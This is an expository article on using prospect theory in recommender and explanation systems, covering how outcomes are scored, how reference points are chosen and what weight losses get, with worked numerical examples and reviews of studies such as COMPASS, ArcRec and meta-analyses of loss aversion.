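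Such a rule matters only where it can change a decision. Suppose a team has time to rewrite one of two prompts. It could raise the acceptance rate of the first from 20% to 29%, or that of the second from 85% to 95%. Measured in percentage points, the second prompt has the larger gain, ten points against nine. If the team values each rate r at r^0.88 instead, the first prompt's gain is larger, at 0.094 against 0.089. COMPASS does not make this kind of decision, because it chooses among existing options for one user at a time. When κ is equal, it picks the option with the highest rate, regardless of which has improved most.

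The exponent would also need justification. With an exponent of 0.88, a rise from 20% to 30% counts for 17% more than a rise from 85% to 95%. With 0.5, it counts for almost twice as much. To choose between these, a designer could decide how much priority the worst-served users should have, or measure how much more they benefit from a better explanation. The 1992 gambles contain no information about either. The curve also doesn't lead the system to try options with little feedback, since an option with one acceptance and one rejection gets the same score as one with fifty of each.

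Data on benefits might even support a curve that bends the other way. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* shows how this could happen.

This 2024 paper uses a standard choice model in which a user compares an item's benefit, part of which is random, with the benefit of taking nothing. If V is the systematic part of the benefit, the user accepts a single item with probability r = e^V / (1 + e^V) and gains ln(1 + e^V) on average. In terms of r, the average gain is −ln(1 − r), which becomes steeper as r rises. Going from 20% to 30% acceptance adds 0.13 in the model's units, while going from 85% to 95% adds 1.10. An item must be much better than the alternative for nearly everyone to accept it, so a very high acceptance rate implies a large benefit. This result assumes that users accept whatever is best for them, and it depends on the shape of the random part. Without such assumptions, we can't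 infer how much users gain from an acceptance rate alone.

### Scoring the outcomes

The alternative is to list what the user gains or loses by accepting an option and by rejecting it, value those outcomes, and combine them with their probabilities:

score = r × V(accept) + (1 − r) × V(reject)

Here r is a plain probability, and the value function applies inside V, to gains and losses. If accepting has the same value for every option, and rejecting has a smaller constant value, the score is linear in r and the designer can choose the option with the highest acceptance rate. Valuing outcomes is worth the extra effort when the options differ in the gains or losses they bring.

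Vazquez counts it as a system failure if a site manager misunderstands a safety-critical plan because the explanation had too much jargon, even though the manager may well have accepted the explanation. The table gives an invented example, with outcomes in minutes relative to having no explanation.

| | Short explanation | Long explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 70% |
| If accepted and understood | 10 saved (90% of cases) | 6 saved (98% of cases) |
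| If accepted and misunderstood | 60 lost (10% of cases) | 64 lost (2% of cases) |
| If rejected | 1 lost | 1 lost |
| COMPASS utility at full match | 17.3 | 16.0 |
| Average minutes saved | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Average value, α = 0.88, λ = 2.25 | −1.6 | 1.4 |

COMPASS would show the short explanation because users accept it more often. The long one saves more time on average because fewer users misunderstand it. With the 1992 value function, the short explanation scores below zero, which makes it worse than showing nothing. The loss weight causes the negative score, since the short explanation scores 2.3 with the same exponent and λ = 1.

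The weighting function applies if the screen states the risk of a misunderstanding. At the 1992 settings, accepting the short explanation then has a value of −8.7 and rejecting it has a value of −2.3. For the long explanation, the values are −1.2 and −2.3. The model would therefore predict that most users reject the short explanation and accept the long one. Here the theory predicts the acceptance rate from the outcomes, whereas COMPASS starts from the acceptance rate.

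A system that scores outcomes can also decide to show nothing. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, define the value of an outing as the benefit of the activity minus the time and money spent on the trip. Under one of their two rules, the system considers only activities that have at least a chosen probability of a value of zero or more, and it makes no recommendation if none qualifies. A threshold of 95% would exclude the short explanation above, because accepting it leads to a loss in 10% of cases, but a threshold of 85% would allow it. The rule considers how often losses occur but not how large they are, so a designer who worries about rare, serious mistakes would also need the average value.

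### Recommenders that value outcomes

A few recommender systems already work in this order. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Personalized Risk Preferences for Recommendation*, treat a purchase as a gamble on the star rating that the buyer will end up giving. Each rating becomes a gain or loss:

x = price × tanh(rating − reference)

The tanh function maps the difference to between −1 and 1, so a buyer cannot gain or lose more than the price. For a $20 product and a reference of 2.5 stars, a five-star experience is a gain of 19.7 and a one-star experience is a loss of 18.1. The value function applies to these amounts, and the weighting function applies to the probability of each rating, which the system estimates from earlier ratings. A logistic choice rule then turns the total into a probability of purchase.

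Ge and colleagues learned the exponents and the other parameters from users' past choices instead of setting the exponents to 0.88. On six datasets, their system's top-ten lists scored 4% to 9% higher than those of the best of four rival systems on a measure that rewards placing the user's actual next choice near the top. Three of the datasets had no prices, so the researchers gave every item in them the same price. The results support the approach as a way of predicting choices, but they provide little evidence about whether prospect theory's curves are the right ones, because the model has so many adjustable parameters.

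The system weights each rating's probability separately, which is risky to copy because the weights need not add up to 1. At the 1992 setting for gains, the weights of five equally likely gains add up to 1.30, which inflates a product's value simply because its ratings are spread out. The 1992 cumulative version of prospect theory avoids this.

Xu and Zhang (2020), in *E-commerce Recommendation with Weighted Expected Utility*, tested a similar model with and without the weighting function. The outcome is the rating minus a reference learned for each user, and price is not included. For baby products on Amazon, the model scored 0.067 on the ranking measure without probability weights and between 0.119 and 0.124 with them. A neural network that did not model gains and losses scored 0.092. For electronics the difference was smaller, 0.095 against 0.103 to 0.111. Without probability weights,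 the model did not beat the neural network in either category. The weighted versions also had more parameters to adjust for each user, which may explain part of their advantage.

The learned curves gave losses only slightly more weight than gains. Xu and Zhang suggest this is because ratings lack the clear scale of money, and a buyer's sense of gain or loss from a rating may be vague. Anyone who tries to value an explanation faces the same difficulty. A minute saved is a fairly stable unit, but one point on a satisfaction scale may mean different things to different users.

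Scoring outcomes is more practical when a product's possible payoffs change over time, as they do for investments and insurance. *IncVNM* (Wei and Liu, 2026) learns a utility function over payoffs, which can score the changed product immediately, when a preference score attached to the product would be out of date. The system learns this function from the order of a user's clicks, assuming that the user prefers products clicked earlier to those clicked later, and any clicked product to any left unclicked. After each page, it changes the function as little as possible to account for the new comparisons. It uses expected utility, with no weighting function.

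COMPASS's counts have the weakness that Wei and Liu describe. If the plans become more complicated, a paragraph that used to take one minute to read may take four. The acceptance rate for paragraphs would still reflect the old plans until enough users had rejected the new paragraphs. A score based on reading time and understanding could change as soon as the system had estimated both for the new text.

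### What the COMPASS user study tested

The *Mind the Prompt* study had 32 participants: 15 AI experts, 13 non-experts and 4 domain experts from finance and management. Each read an explanation of a plan and rated its detail, tone and format from 1 to 5. They then chose the detail, tone and format they preferred and rated a second explanation that a language model wrote to match. They did this for the building site and for a farm. The table shows how many second ratings were higher than, equal to or lower than the first, with three ratings per person in each case.

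| Group | Building site: higher / equal / lower | Farm: higher / equal / lower |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 21 / 14 / 10 | 24 / 10 / 11 |
| Non-experts | 16 / 10 / 13 | 17 / 15 / 7 |
| Domain experts | 3 / 2 / 7 | 4 / 3 / 5 |

AI experts and non-experts gave higher ratings more often than lower ones, while the four domain experts gave lower ratings more often. The clearest improvement was in how AI experts, who had first received a paragraph, rated the format. On the building site, nine of the 15 rated the second format higher and one rated it lower.

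The study compares two explanations. COMPASS computed the settings for the first from starting values based on domain knowledge, and the participants chose the settings for the second. No participant saw an explanation selected by a different score, such as one that replaces r^0.88 with a straight line, so the ratings do not test the formula.

Even the comparison between the two explanations is uncertain. The first set of questions asked how appropriate the detail, tone and format were, and the second asked whether they were better, so a 4 in both rounds may not mean nothing changed. Participants also did not always perceive the settings as the designers intended. Of the 19 people who received a highly detailed explanation of the building-site plan, 12 described it as a summary. If users do the same in practice, the acceptance count for long explanations will partly reflect opinions of text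 that seemed short.

Participants also rated one outcome, whether the second explanation helped them understand the plan. Almost all the domain experts gave the explanation a high score for this, although most of their building-site ratings for detail, tone and format had fallen. Four people are too few to establish a pattern, but feeding their lower ratings back into COMPASS would have steered it away from explanations they found helpful.

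## Setting the reference point

After deciding which outcomes to score, a designer still has to choose a reference point to measure them from. COMPASS has no working reference point, and KTO takes its baseline from the model it is training. Prospect theory leaves the choice open. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1991 that the reference point is usually a person's current position, but that aspirations, expectations, norms and comparisons with other people can influence it.

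### The candidates and the records they need

Suppose a navigation app offers a driver a 30-minute route with a $6 toll. The table compares this route with seven possible reference points, using invented figures.

| Reference point | Example | Gain or loss | What the system has to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | The driver's current route takes 35 minutes | 5 minutes gained | What the user does without the option |
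| Last option seen | The app's previous suggestion took 28 minutes | 2 minutes lost | Each option shown, and whether the user looked at it |
| Expectation | The driver expected 32 minutes | 2 minutes gained | Forecasts on the screen, past results or the user's own estimate |
| Goal | The driver has to arrive within 25 minutes | 5 minutes lost | A deadline or target from the user |
| Usual price | Tolls on this trip are usually $5 | $1 lost | Prices the user has paid or seen, with dates |
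| Best rival option | Another route takes 27 minutes | 3 minutes lost | Everything else on offer, including outside the app |
| The system's recommendation | The app recommends a 26-minute route | 4 minutes lost | Which option carried the recommendation |

The route is a gain compared with the driver's current route or expectation, and a loss compared with any of the other reference points. Several of these reference points may matter to the same driver. On an ordinary morning, the driver may compare the route with the current one, but on the way to an interview, the driver may compare the arrival time with the deadline instead.

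A goal can serve as a reference point even for experienced people. Barberis cites a study by Pope and Schweitzer, which found that professional golfers put more effort into putts for par, the standard number of strokes for a hole, than into other putts. This fits loss aversion with par as the reference point, because missing the putt means finishing the hole over par, which counts as a loss.

The designer also has to decide which outcomes to add together before comparing the total with the reference point. Barberis describes the same problem for investors, who may measure gains in their total wealth, in all their shares or in a single share, and may check them monthly or yearly. A driver who loses four minutes on Monday and gains six on Tuesday has a loss and a gain if each day is counted separately, but a single two-minute gain if the days are added together.

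### Expectations as the reference point

The best-known theory of where reference points come from is by Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*. They take the reference point to be what a person recently expected to happen. A person who was unsure has several reference points, each weighted by the probability they gave it:

U = Σᵢ pᵢ m(xᵢ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ v(m(xᵢ) − m(rⱼ))

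Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ, and qⱼ is the probability the person had assigned to outcome rⱼ. The function m gives the value of an outcome in itself. The second sum compares every possible outcome with every outcome the person had expected, and applies the value function to each difference.

For example, suppose an explanation saves a user either 10 minutes or nothing. Let m be the number of minutes saved, and let v be linear, with losses multiplied by 2.25. If the user expected an 80% chance of success, success is worth 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 12, and failure is worth −0.8 × 22.5 = −18. If the user expected a 20% chance, success is worth 18 and failure −4.5. Raising the user's expectations therefore makes success less valuable and failure much worse.

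Expectations in this theory are rational, meaning they must match what the person will actually choose. Someone who knows they will turn down a toll road cannot expect to take it. Kőszegi and Rabin show that people will pay more for a product if they had thought they were likely to buy it, or had expected a higher price. In the first case, going without the product feels like a loss, and in the second, paying for it feels like a smaller loss.

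To use prospect theory, a system needs a record of what the user expected before seeing the option. A forecast shown on the screen is the easiest expectation to record. If the app promises 20 minutes and the trip takes 24, the trip counts as a 4-minute loss, even if the driver's old route took 35. Without a forecast, the designer has to ask users what they expected or estimate it from past results.

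### Which reference point people use

In *Searching for the Reference Point*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020) compared six rules for setting the reference point in an experiment with 139 students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova. Each person made 70 choices between two money gambles and had a one-in-three chance of playing one of their choices for real. On average, those who played won more than half an average week's salary, on top of a participation fee.

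The researchers chose the gambles so that the rules implied very different reference points. As an example, the table uses a choice between a gamble that pays 100 or nothing with equal probability and one that pays 75 with probability 25% and 25 otherwise. It shows the reference point under each rule for this choice, and the estimated share of people in the experiment who used the rule.

| Rule | Reference point in the example | Share of people |
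|---|---|---|
| Status quo: the participation fee, with no winnings | 0 | 30% |
| MaxMin: the most a person can be sure of getting | 25 | 30% |
| MinMax: the smaller of the two top prizes | 75 | 10% |
| The most likely single outcome | 25 | 1% |
| The average payoff of each gamble | 50 and 37.5 | 6% |
| The gamble itself, with all its outcomes | 100 or 0, and 75 or 25 | 20% |

Baillon and colleagues estimated these shares together with the exponent, the loss weight and the probability weights, so that a difference in loss aversion would not be mistaken for a difference in reference points. The shares are uncertain by about five percentage points. For 107 people, the probability of using one particular rule was at least 50%. For about 70% of them, that rule was the status quo or MaxMin.

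The low share for the gamble itself is evidence against the idea that people generally use their expectations as the reference point, since this rule is one version of Kőszegi and Rabin's theory. However, they proposed that version for decisions whose outcomes come much later, such as buying insurance. Baillon and colleagues could not estimate another version, in which the reference point is the option a person prefers. Their result also depends on probability weighting, since removing it from the two rules that give each gamble its own reference point lowered the share for the gamble itself to 10% and raised the share for MaxMin to 44%.

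If MaxMin describes users as well, a system can change their reference point by adding a safe option. Suppose an app shows a route that may save 25 minutes or nothing. If the app adds a route that is certain to save 10 minutes, saving nothing then counts as a loss of 10 minutes. A designer who ignores this would give the risky route the same score with or without the safe one.

The experiment supports the status quo as a starting assumption, but the status quo described only about a third of the participants. The experiment also tested only rules based on the payoffs and probabilities shown to participants, which left out goals and past choices. Baillon and colleagues expect past prices and purchases to matter when people shop.

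### Options with several attributes

Most options differ in more than one attribute, so the designer has to choose a reference point for each. Suppose route A takes 30 minutes and costs $6, route B takes 20 minutes and costs $12, and a minute is worth $0.80 to the driver. B saves $8 worth of time for an extra $6, so with a linear score B comes out $2 ahead whatever the reference points are.

With α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25 applied to time and money separately, as in Tversky and Kahneman's 1991 extension, a driver whose reference point is A scores B as

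8^0.88 − 2.25 × 6^0.88 = 6.2 − 10.9 = −4.7

A itself scores zero, so the driver keeps A. For a driver whose reference point is B, A saves $6 and loses $8 worth of time:

6^0.88 − 2.25 × 8^0.88 = 4.8 − 14.0 = −9.2

This driver keeps B. With the logistic choice rule and a temperature of 5, the model predicts that 28% of drivers who now use A will accept B, compared with 60% under the straight line. B saves 10 minutes, but it would have to save about 19 for half of these drivers to accept it. Under the straight line, 7.5 minutes would be enough.

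The reference point need not be either route. The table gives the scores for five possibilities.

| Reference point | Score of A | Score of B | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0 | −4.7 | A |
| Route B | −9.2 | 0 | B |
| A usual trip of 25 minutes and $9 | −5.0 | −2.5 | B |
| The better value of each attribute: 20 minutes and $6 | −14.0 | −10.9 | B |
| The worse value of each attribute: 30 minutes and $12 | 4.8 | 6.2 | B |

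B wins unless the reference point is at or near A. The reference point of 20 minutes and $6 does not match any actual route. Baillon and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about whether people compare an option with one complete alternative or use a separate reference point for each attribute, perhaps taken from different alternatives. A system that records only the user's current product can represent only the first kind of comparison.

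The driver may also combine the attributes instead of judging each one separately. If the screen shows one total cost, $30 for A and $28 for B, the value function applies only to the $2 difference. A driver who uses A sees B as a $2 gain, and a driver who uses B sees A as a $2 loss, so both prefer B. The designer should apply the value function to the quantities that users compare, which depend partly on the layout of the screen.

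### When the recommendation becomes the reference point

A system can also set the reference point by recommending something. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who chooses between a safe and a risky action after an algorithm recommends one. For example, a doctor may order a test (safe) or skip it (risky). The doctor and the algorithm each have information the other lacks.

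Let c₁ be the cost of an unnecessary test and c₂ the cost of missing an illness. A doctor who minimises the average cost skips the test if the probability p of illness satisfies

p ≤ c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

A good recommendation should change p, because it tells the doctor something about the patient. In the model it also changes the threshold. A mistake made against the algorithm's advice carries an extra cost for the doctor, Δ₁ for an unnecessary test and Δ₂ for a missed illness. The thresholds become:

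c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ₂) if the algorithm recommends the test

(c₁ + Δ₁) / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ₁) if it recommends skipping the test

McLaughlin and Spiess show that loss aversion produces exactly these extra penalties. Suppose the doctor uses the result of following the advice as the reference point. If the algorithm recommends the test and the doctor skips it, a missed illness is a loss of c₂ compared with that result, and a healthy patient is a gain of c₁. Multiplying the loss by λ has the same effect as setting Δ₂ = (λ − 1)c₂. By the same reasoning, Δ₁ = (λ − 1)c₁. The derivation uses a straight-line value function.

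Suppose an unnecessary test does 1 unit of harm, a missed illness does 3, and λ is 2.25. Without advice, the doctor skips the test if the risk of illness is at most 25%. This threshold falls to 13% if the algorithm recommends the test and rises to 43% if it recommends skipping it. A doctor who puts the risk at 20% after considering a recommendation to test would therefore order the test, although skipping it would do less harm on average.

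Stronger recommendation dependence makes people follow the advice more often and raises the average loss from their decisions, because they make less use of what only they know. If the algorithm has little information and the extra losses are large, giving advice can be worse than giving none.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest giving a recommendation less often if people are especially reluctant to overrule it. A doctor may fear a missed illness far more than a wasted test, so the algorithm should recommend the test in fewer borderline cases. They also suggest making no recommendation when the algorithm's prediction is uncertain. If withholding a recommendation has no downside of its own, a suitable rule of this kind leads to decisions at least as good, on average, as those of the person alone or the algorithm alone.

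Their main example shows how much withholding a recommendation can help. The person and the algorithm each see an independent number, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two add up to at least 1. The table gives the average cost per decision, using the costs of 1 and 3 from above. In the second row, the algorithm recommends the safe action when its number is above one half. In the third row, it makes no recommendation when its number is in the middle third of the range.

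| What the algorithm shows | Average cost, λ = 1 | Average cost, λ = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| A safe or risky recommendation | 0.188 | 0.211 |
| A safe or risky recommendation, or silence | 0.125 | 0.135 |

Loss aversion raises the cost of the two-way recommendation by about 12%, but the advice is still much better than none. Allowing silence lowers the cost in both columns because the person can infer from it that the algorithm's number is in the middle. The reduction is larger with loss aversion (0.075, versus 0.063 without it) because silence also leaves the person's threshold at 25%.

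The same problem can arise when a system displays a risk score without advice, since a doctor may read a high score as a recommendation to test. McLaughlin and Spiess show that hiding scores near the threshold can improve decisions in this case, even though it removes information. Without recommendation dependence, hiding them could only do harm. A missing score also must not signal high or low risk. If the system hid only moderately high scores, users would soon learn to read a missing score as a warning.

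McLaughlin and Spiess did not test the model on people. They cite experiments in which people followed an algorithm more closely if they saw its advice before forming their own judgment, and a study by Albright that found recommendations changed how judges weighed risks in bail decisions. These results fit the model, but anchoring or trust in the algorithm could also explain why people rely more on advice that comes first. Fear of an audit or a lawsuit could produce the same thresholds as loss aversion. In that case, a hospital could influence decisions more by changing how it reviews mistakes than by changing what the software displays.

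A direct test would show everyone the same risk score and explain the cut-off that turns it into a recommendation, but print the recommendation for only half of them. The printed recommendation would add no information about the patient, so any difference in decisions between the two groups would come from seeing it.

### Inferring reference points from purchase records

Designers of recommender systems rarely know a user's reference point, but they often have a long record of the user's purchases. *Modeling Reference-dependent Choices with Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArcRec, which treats everything a customer has bought as a reference point. ArcRec compares a new product with each earlier purchase, separately for attributes such as brand and size, and gives more weight to purchases that resemble the new product.

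Other customers' purchases also contribute. ArcRec links two products if at least one customer has bought both and they share an attribute, such as the brand. A neural network passes information along these links, so that a customer with only one purchase still has a fairly detailed reference point. In each comparison, the score has a term for how well the attributes match and a term for price:

price sensitivity × (price of the earlier purchase − price of the new product)

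Zhang and colleagues tested ArcRec on records from a cosmetics shop on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, with 17,590 customers, 6,989 products and 204,407 purchases. They hid each customer's last purchase and had the system rank all the products that the customer had not bought before. ArcRec placed the hidden purchase in the top five for 9.4% of customers, compared with 8.6% for the best of 14 other systems. Removing the links between products lowered ArcRec's result to 8.7%. Using links that ignored attributes lowered it to 8.4%, which supports comparing products separately on each attribute.

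ArcRec also did better than its rivals on new products. Zhang and colleagues removed 1.5% of the products from the training data and had the system rank them for each customer. A product the customer had bought was in the top five 29.8% of the time, compared with 25.7% for the best rival. The system can still compare a new lipstick's brand and price with earlier purchases.

These results show that past purchases help predict the next one. They are weaker evidence that past purchases serve as reference points, because people with stable tastes would also keep buying similar products. The price term is linear, with no loss weight, so a product $5 above an earlier price loses as much as a product $5 below it gains. Zhang and colleagues did not compare past purchases with another reference point, such as a rival product's current price.

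Li and Zhao (2023), in *Probe*, made such a comparison for customers of Steam, an online shop for computer games. In their model, a customer wants one game and can buy it alone or in a discounted bundle. Suppose the game costs $20, a second game costs $15 and the bundle costs $28. If the customer buys the bundle and later wants the second game, the bundle has saved $7 over buying the games separately. If not, buying only the first game would have saved $8.

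The model has four versions with different reference points: the more expensive choice, the cheaper choice, the single game and the bundle. Li and Zhao fitted each version to records of 197,438 purchases by 20,899 customers. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if the model finds most bundle purchases and raises few false alarms. The version with the more expensive choice as its reference point scored 0.71, and the others scored between 0.44 and 0.55. The best rival system, which has no reference point, scored 0.69. Li and Zhao conclude that most customers think about what they save.

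The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the scores suggest. If the reference point is the more expensive choice, the customer sees savings of $7 and $8. If it is the cheaper choice, the customer sees the same amounts as extra costs of choosing the other option. With equal exponents for gains and losses, the two versions give the same difference in value between bundle and game, except that λ multiplies it when the amounts are costs. The model can still make the same predictions in both versions, because it also learns a value for each game and can scale these values by λ. The gap between 0.71 and 0.55 may therefore come from differences in training rather than from how customers think.

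Another weakness of the data is that Steam's records do not show which choices a customer saw. For each bundle purchase, Li and Zhao assumed that the customer had wanted the game they later played the longest. For each single purchase, they assumed that the customer had seen the cheapest bundle containing that game, so a customer who never saw the bundle counts as having rejected it. A designer who wants to study reference points should log every option on the screen, since nobody can reliably recover this information afterwards.

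### When the system moves the reference point

If users measure options against what they have seen before, each option changes the value of the next. A simple way to model this is to move the reference point r part of the way towards each new outcome x:

new r = old r + g × (x − old r)

With g = 0 the reference point never moves, and with g = 1 it is always the last outcome. Zhang and colleagues set the reference price of simulated customers to the average of all past outcomes, which corresponds to a g that shrinks as the number of outcomes grows.

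Suppose an app has saved a driver 10 minutes a day, and then finds a route that saves 30. With g = 0.3, the reference point rises from 10 to 16. A route that saves 12 minutes would have been a gain of 2 minutes the day before, with a value of 1.8. It is now a loss of 4 minutes, with a value of −7.6, although the commute takes the same time in both cases.

This can lead a system to hold back good options. The table compares three sequences of routes for a driver whose reference point starts at 10 and then equals the previous day's saving.

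| Minutes saved on days 1, 2 and 3 | Total minutes | Sum of values, α = 0.88, λ = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 | 42 | 6.8 |
| 18, 14, 10 | 42 | −9.0 |
| 18, 18, 18 | 54 | 6.2 |

A system that maximises the sum of values would start with the slower routes and improve them gradually, although the driver would save 12 more minutes by taking the best route every day. Kőszegi and Rabin's formula avoids this result in the example because it also counts the outcome itself. Adding the minutes to the sums gives 48.8, 33.0 and 60.2, so taking the best route every day ranks first. Barberis also notes that people surely care about levels as well as changes. In the Moldovan experiment, counting the outcome itself did not help predict choices with reference points such as the status quo. A designer may therefore leave the outcome itself out of a model that predicts a single choice, but should include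 it in a score used to plan several steps ahead.

Raising the reference point lowers the value of rejecting an option as well as the value of accepting it, so users do not necessarily reject more options. Suppose a driver expects to save 12 minutes, and the app offers a route that saves 5. Accepting is a loss of 7 minutes, with a value of −12.5. If rejecting the route saves nothing, it is a loss of 12 minutes, with a value of −20.0, so the driver should still accept. A designer who moves the reference point but leaves the value of rejection at zero would wrongly predict a refusal. Earlier good options can lower acceptance if users think they can find something equally good elsewhere, or if the options have several attributes. For example, a driver who has used route B for a month may refuse to go back to A.

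### Checking for a wrong reference point

Barberis recommends working out what the theory predicts under several plausible definitions of gains and losses, and testing each against data. A designer of an adaptive system can do this by fitting the same model with each candidate reference point and comparing how well each version predicts choices left out of the fitting. Baillon and colleagues left out one question at a time and predicted about 70% of the answers correctly. When they asked five questions twice, people gave the same answer 69% of the time, so a better set of reference points could hardly have improved the predictions. A designer needs a similar measure of consistency to tell whether poor predictions come from a wrong reference point or from users answering inconsistently.

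Acceptance rates can show both what rejection is worth to the user and where the reference point lies, but the two are easy to confuse. For an option with one attribute and a certain outcome, the model predicts 50% acceptance when accepting and rejecting are equally good, wherever the reference point lies. The attribute level at which this happens shows what rejection is worth to the user. The reference point appears as a kink in the acceptance curve, where acceptance responds more strongly to changes just below the point than just above it. If the designer has set the reference point at a saving of 5 minutes and the kink appears at 12, the designer's setting is probably wrong. To find the kink, the system needs options on both sides of it. The logistic rule is also steepest at 50% acceptance, so the designer has to account for that before attributing a steep stretch to loss aversion.

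Experiments give clearer evidence than past records, because users with different histories also differ in other ways. The system could randomly show some users a better route and others a worse one, then offer everyone the same two routes. If the last option seen is the reference point, the two groups should choose differently. The earlier routes should be equally reliable, so that users don't learn different things about the app. To test whether a goal acts as the reference point, the designer could ask half the users for their desired arrival time before showing the routes and the other half afterwards.

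A test of loss aversion also needs a choice in which the candidate reference points are the same. For choices that mix gains and losses, Baillon and colleagues suggest including an option whose worst outcome is no change. If no other option guarantees a gain, the reference point is then zero both for people who compare outcomes with the status quo and for people who compare them with the most they can be sure of getting. In an app, this option could be a visible button for keeping the current route.

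## Setting the weight on losses

Suppose an assistant can interrupt a user with a suggestion that helps with probability p and otherwise annoys the user by the same amount. Silence leaves the user at the reference point. If g is the size of both the benefit and the annoyance, interrupting has a positive value when

p × g^α > (1 − p) × λ × g^α

The g^α cancels, so the assistant should speak only if p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). The table applies this threshold to 10,000 chances to interrupt, assuming every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally common.

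| λ | Threshold for p | Interruptions | Helpful | Annoying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5,000 | 3,750 | 1,250 |
| 1.31 | 57% | 4,329 | 3,392 | 937 |
| 1.955 | 66% | 3,384 | 2,811 | 573 |
| 2.25 | 69% | 3,077 | 2,604 | 473 |

Moving from λ = 1 to the 1992 value of 2.25 avoids 777 annoying interruptions, but the user also misses 1,146 helpful ones.

The benefit and the annoyance will rarely be equal. If the annoyance is only a quarter of the benefit and the value function is a straight line, the threshold is λ/(4 + λ), which is 20% at λ = 1 and 36% at λ = 2.25. Only the product of λ and the size of the annoyance matters here, so a designer who underestimates the annoyance by half gets the same wrong threshold as one who sets λ to half its proper value. If users have said how many minutes they would give up to avoid an interruption, their answers may already include loss aversion, and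 applying λ would then count it twice.

### Two averages

The values in the middle rows of the table come from two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combines 607 estimates of λ from 150 papers in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. Their average is 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true average lies between 1.820 and 2.102. The calculation gives less weight to imprecise estimates and allows for similarities between estimates from the same paper.

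*A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts* (Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, 2018) estimates the weight on losses at 1.31. It uses only published experiments on gambles that mix gains and losses and for which the original answers were available, which left 19 estimates from 17 articles. It fits the same version of prospect theory to every dataset, with one exponent for both gains and losses. *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* (Zeif and Yechiam, 2022) points out that the lower end of the confidence interval was 1.1 and that only six of the 19 estimates showed statistically significant loss aversion.

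The two teams looked at different studies and treated them differently. Brown and colleagues took each λ as reported, whatever model or type of data it came from. In their 2021 working paper, they found higher values in field experiments than in laboratory ones, and higher values among the general public than among university students. Values were also higher in papers that averaged λ across individuals, because a few very loss-averse people pull the average up. In the 85 cases with both a mean and a median across individuals, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71, so medians are a better guide for a designer who wants one λ for everyone.

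Selective publication does not explain the gap between 1.31 and 1.955. It should have raised Walasek and colleagues' estimate of 1.31 at least as much as Brown and colleagues' 1.955, because only the latter included some unpublished papers. Brown and colleagues estimate that λ is about 0.27 lower in unpublished papers than in published ones, although this difference could be due to chance.

Refitting one model makes the studies easier to compare, but 19 datasets are a small basis for a general value. The larger collection better shows how much λ varies. Its average of 1.955 has a narrow interval, but the results of individual papers vary with a standard deviation of about 0.74. Under the distribution that Brown and colleagues fitted, about eight in ten papers would have a λ between 1.1 and 2.9, which would put the assistant's threshold between 52% and 74%. The study features that Brown and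 colleagues recorded explained only 14% of the variation, so a designer cannot find the right λ by looking up a similar study. In addition, 83% of the studies used money.

### Definitions and exponents

Researchers define λ in several ways. Kahneman and Tversky originally compared a loss with a gain of the same size, using the ratio −v(−x)/v(x). The 1992 paper takes this ratio at one unit of money. Köbberling and Wakker later used the ratio of the slope of v just below the reference point to the slope just above it. If gains and losses have the same exponent, all three definitions give the same number.

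If gains and losses have different exponents, the relative weight on losses depends on the size of the outcome. Suppose the exponent is 0.88 for gains and 0.80 for losses, λ is 2, and x is in minutes. A one-minute loss then counts twice as much as a one-minute gain, but a 30-minute loss counts only about 1.5 times as much as a 30-minute gain. As x approaches zero, the ratio of the loss slope to the gain slope grows without limit. The value of λ also depends on the unit, because describing the same choices in seconds requires a λ of about 2.8. A designer can avoid these problems by using the same exponent for gains and losses.

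As with the 1992 answers, the λ that fits a given answer depends on the exponent. If someone accepts an even chance of a gain or a loss only when the gain is at least k times the loss, and the model has no probability weights, then

λ = k^α

For k = 2, this gives a λ of 2 with a straight line and 1.41 with an exponent of 0.5. Brown and colleagues found that the choice of formula made little difference to the average λ across studies, so it probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement in the literature. The choice still matters when a designer takes a λ estimated with one formula and uses it in another.

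### Loss aversion or inertia?

Some researchers doubt that loss aversion is a general tendency. Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, argue that social scientists have continued to believe in it despite evidence to the contrary. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, summarises one of the main objections, which is that people's reluctance to give up what they have may come from inertia, since keeping things as they are requires no action.

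A driver who keeps an old route may therefore dislike the possible loss of time, or may not bother to change. The two explanations predict different responses when the stakes grow. Suppose a new route is equally likely to save 10 minutes or lose 6, for an average saving of 2. A driver with a straight-line value function and a λ of 2 rejects it, and also rejects a route that is equally likely to save 20 minutes or lose 12. A driver with no loss aversion but a fixed reluctance to switch, equivalent to 3 minutes, rejects the first route and accepts the second, which saves 4 minutes on average. The score for this second driver should include a fixed penalty for switching rather than a larger λ.

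Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, answered the critics with data from 17,720 people. In four surveys of American households, participants considered investments with an even chance of gaining a fixed amount or losing an amount that varied. When the gain was $100, 25% accepted a possible loss of $50 and about 4% accepted a possible loss of $100. The median λ was 2.0. Critics had suggested that people refuse such investments out of ordinary caution about sums that matter to students, but the surveys included more than 3,000 millionaires, whose median λ was also 2.0.

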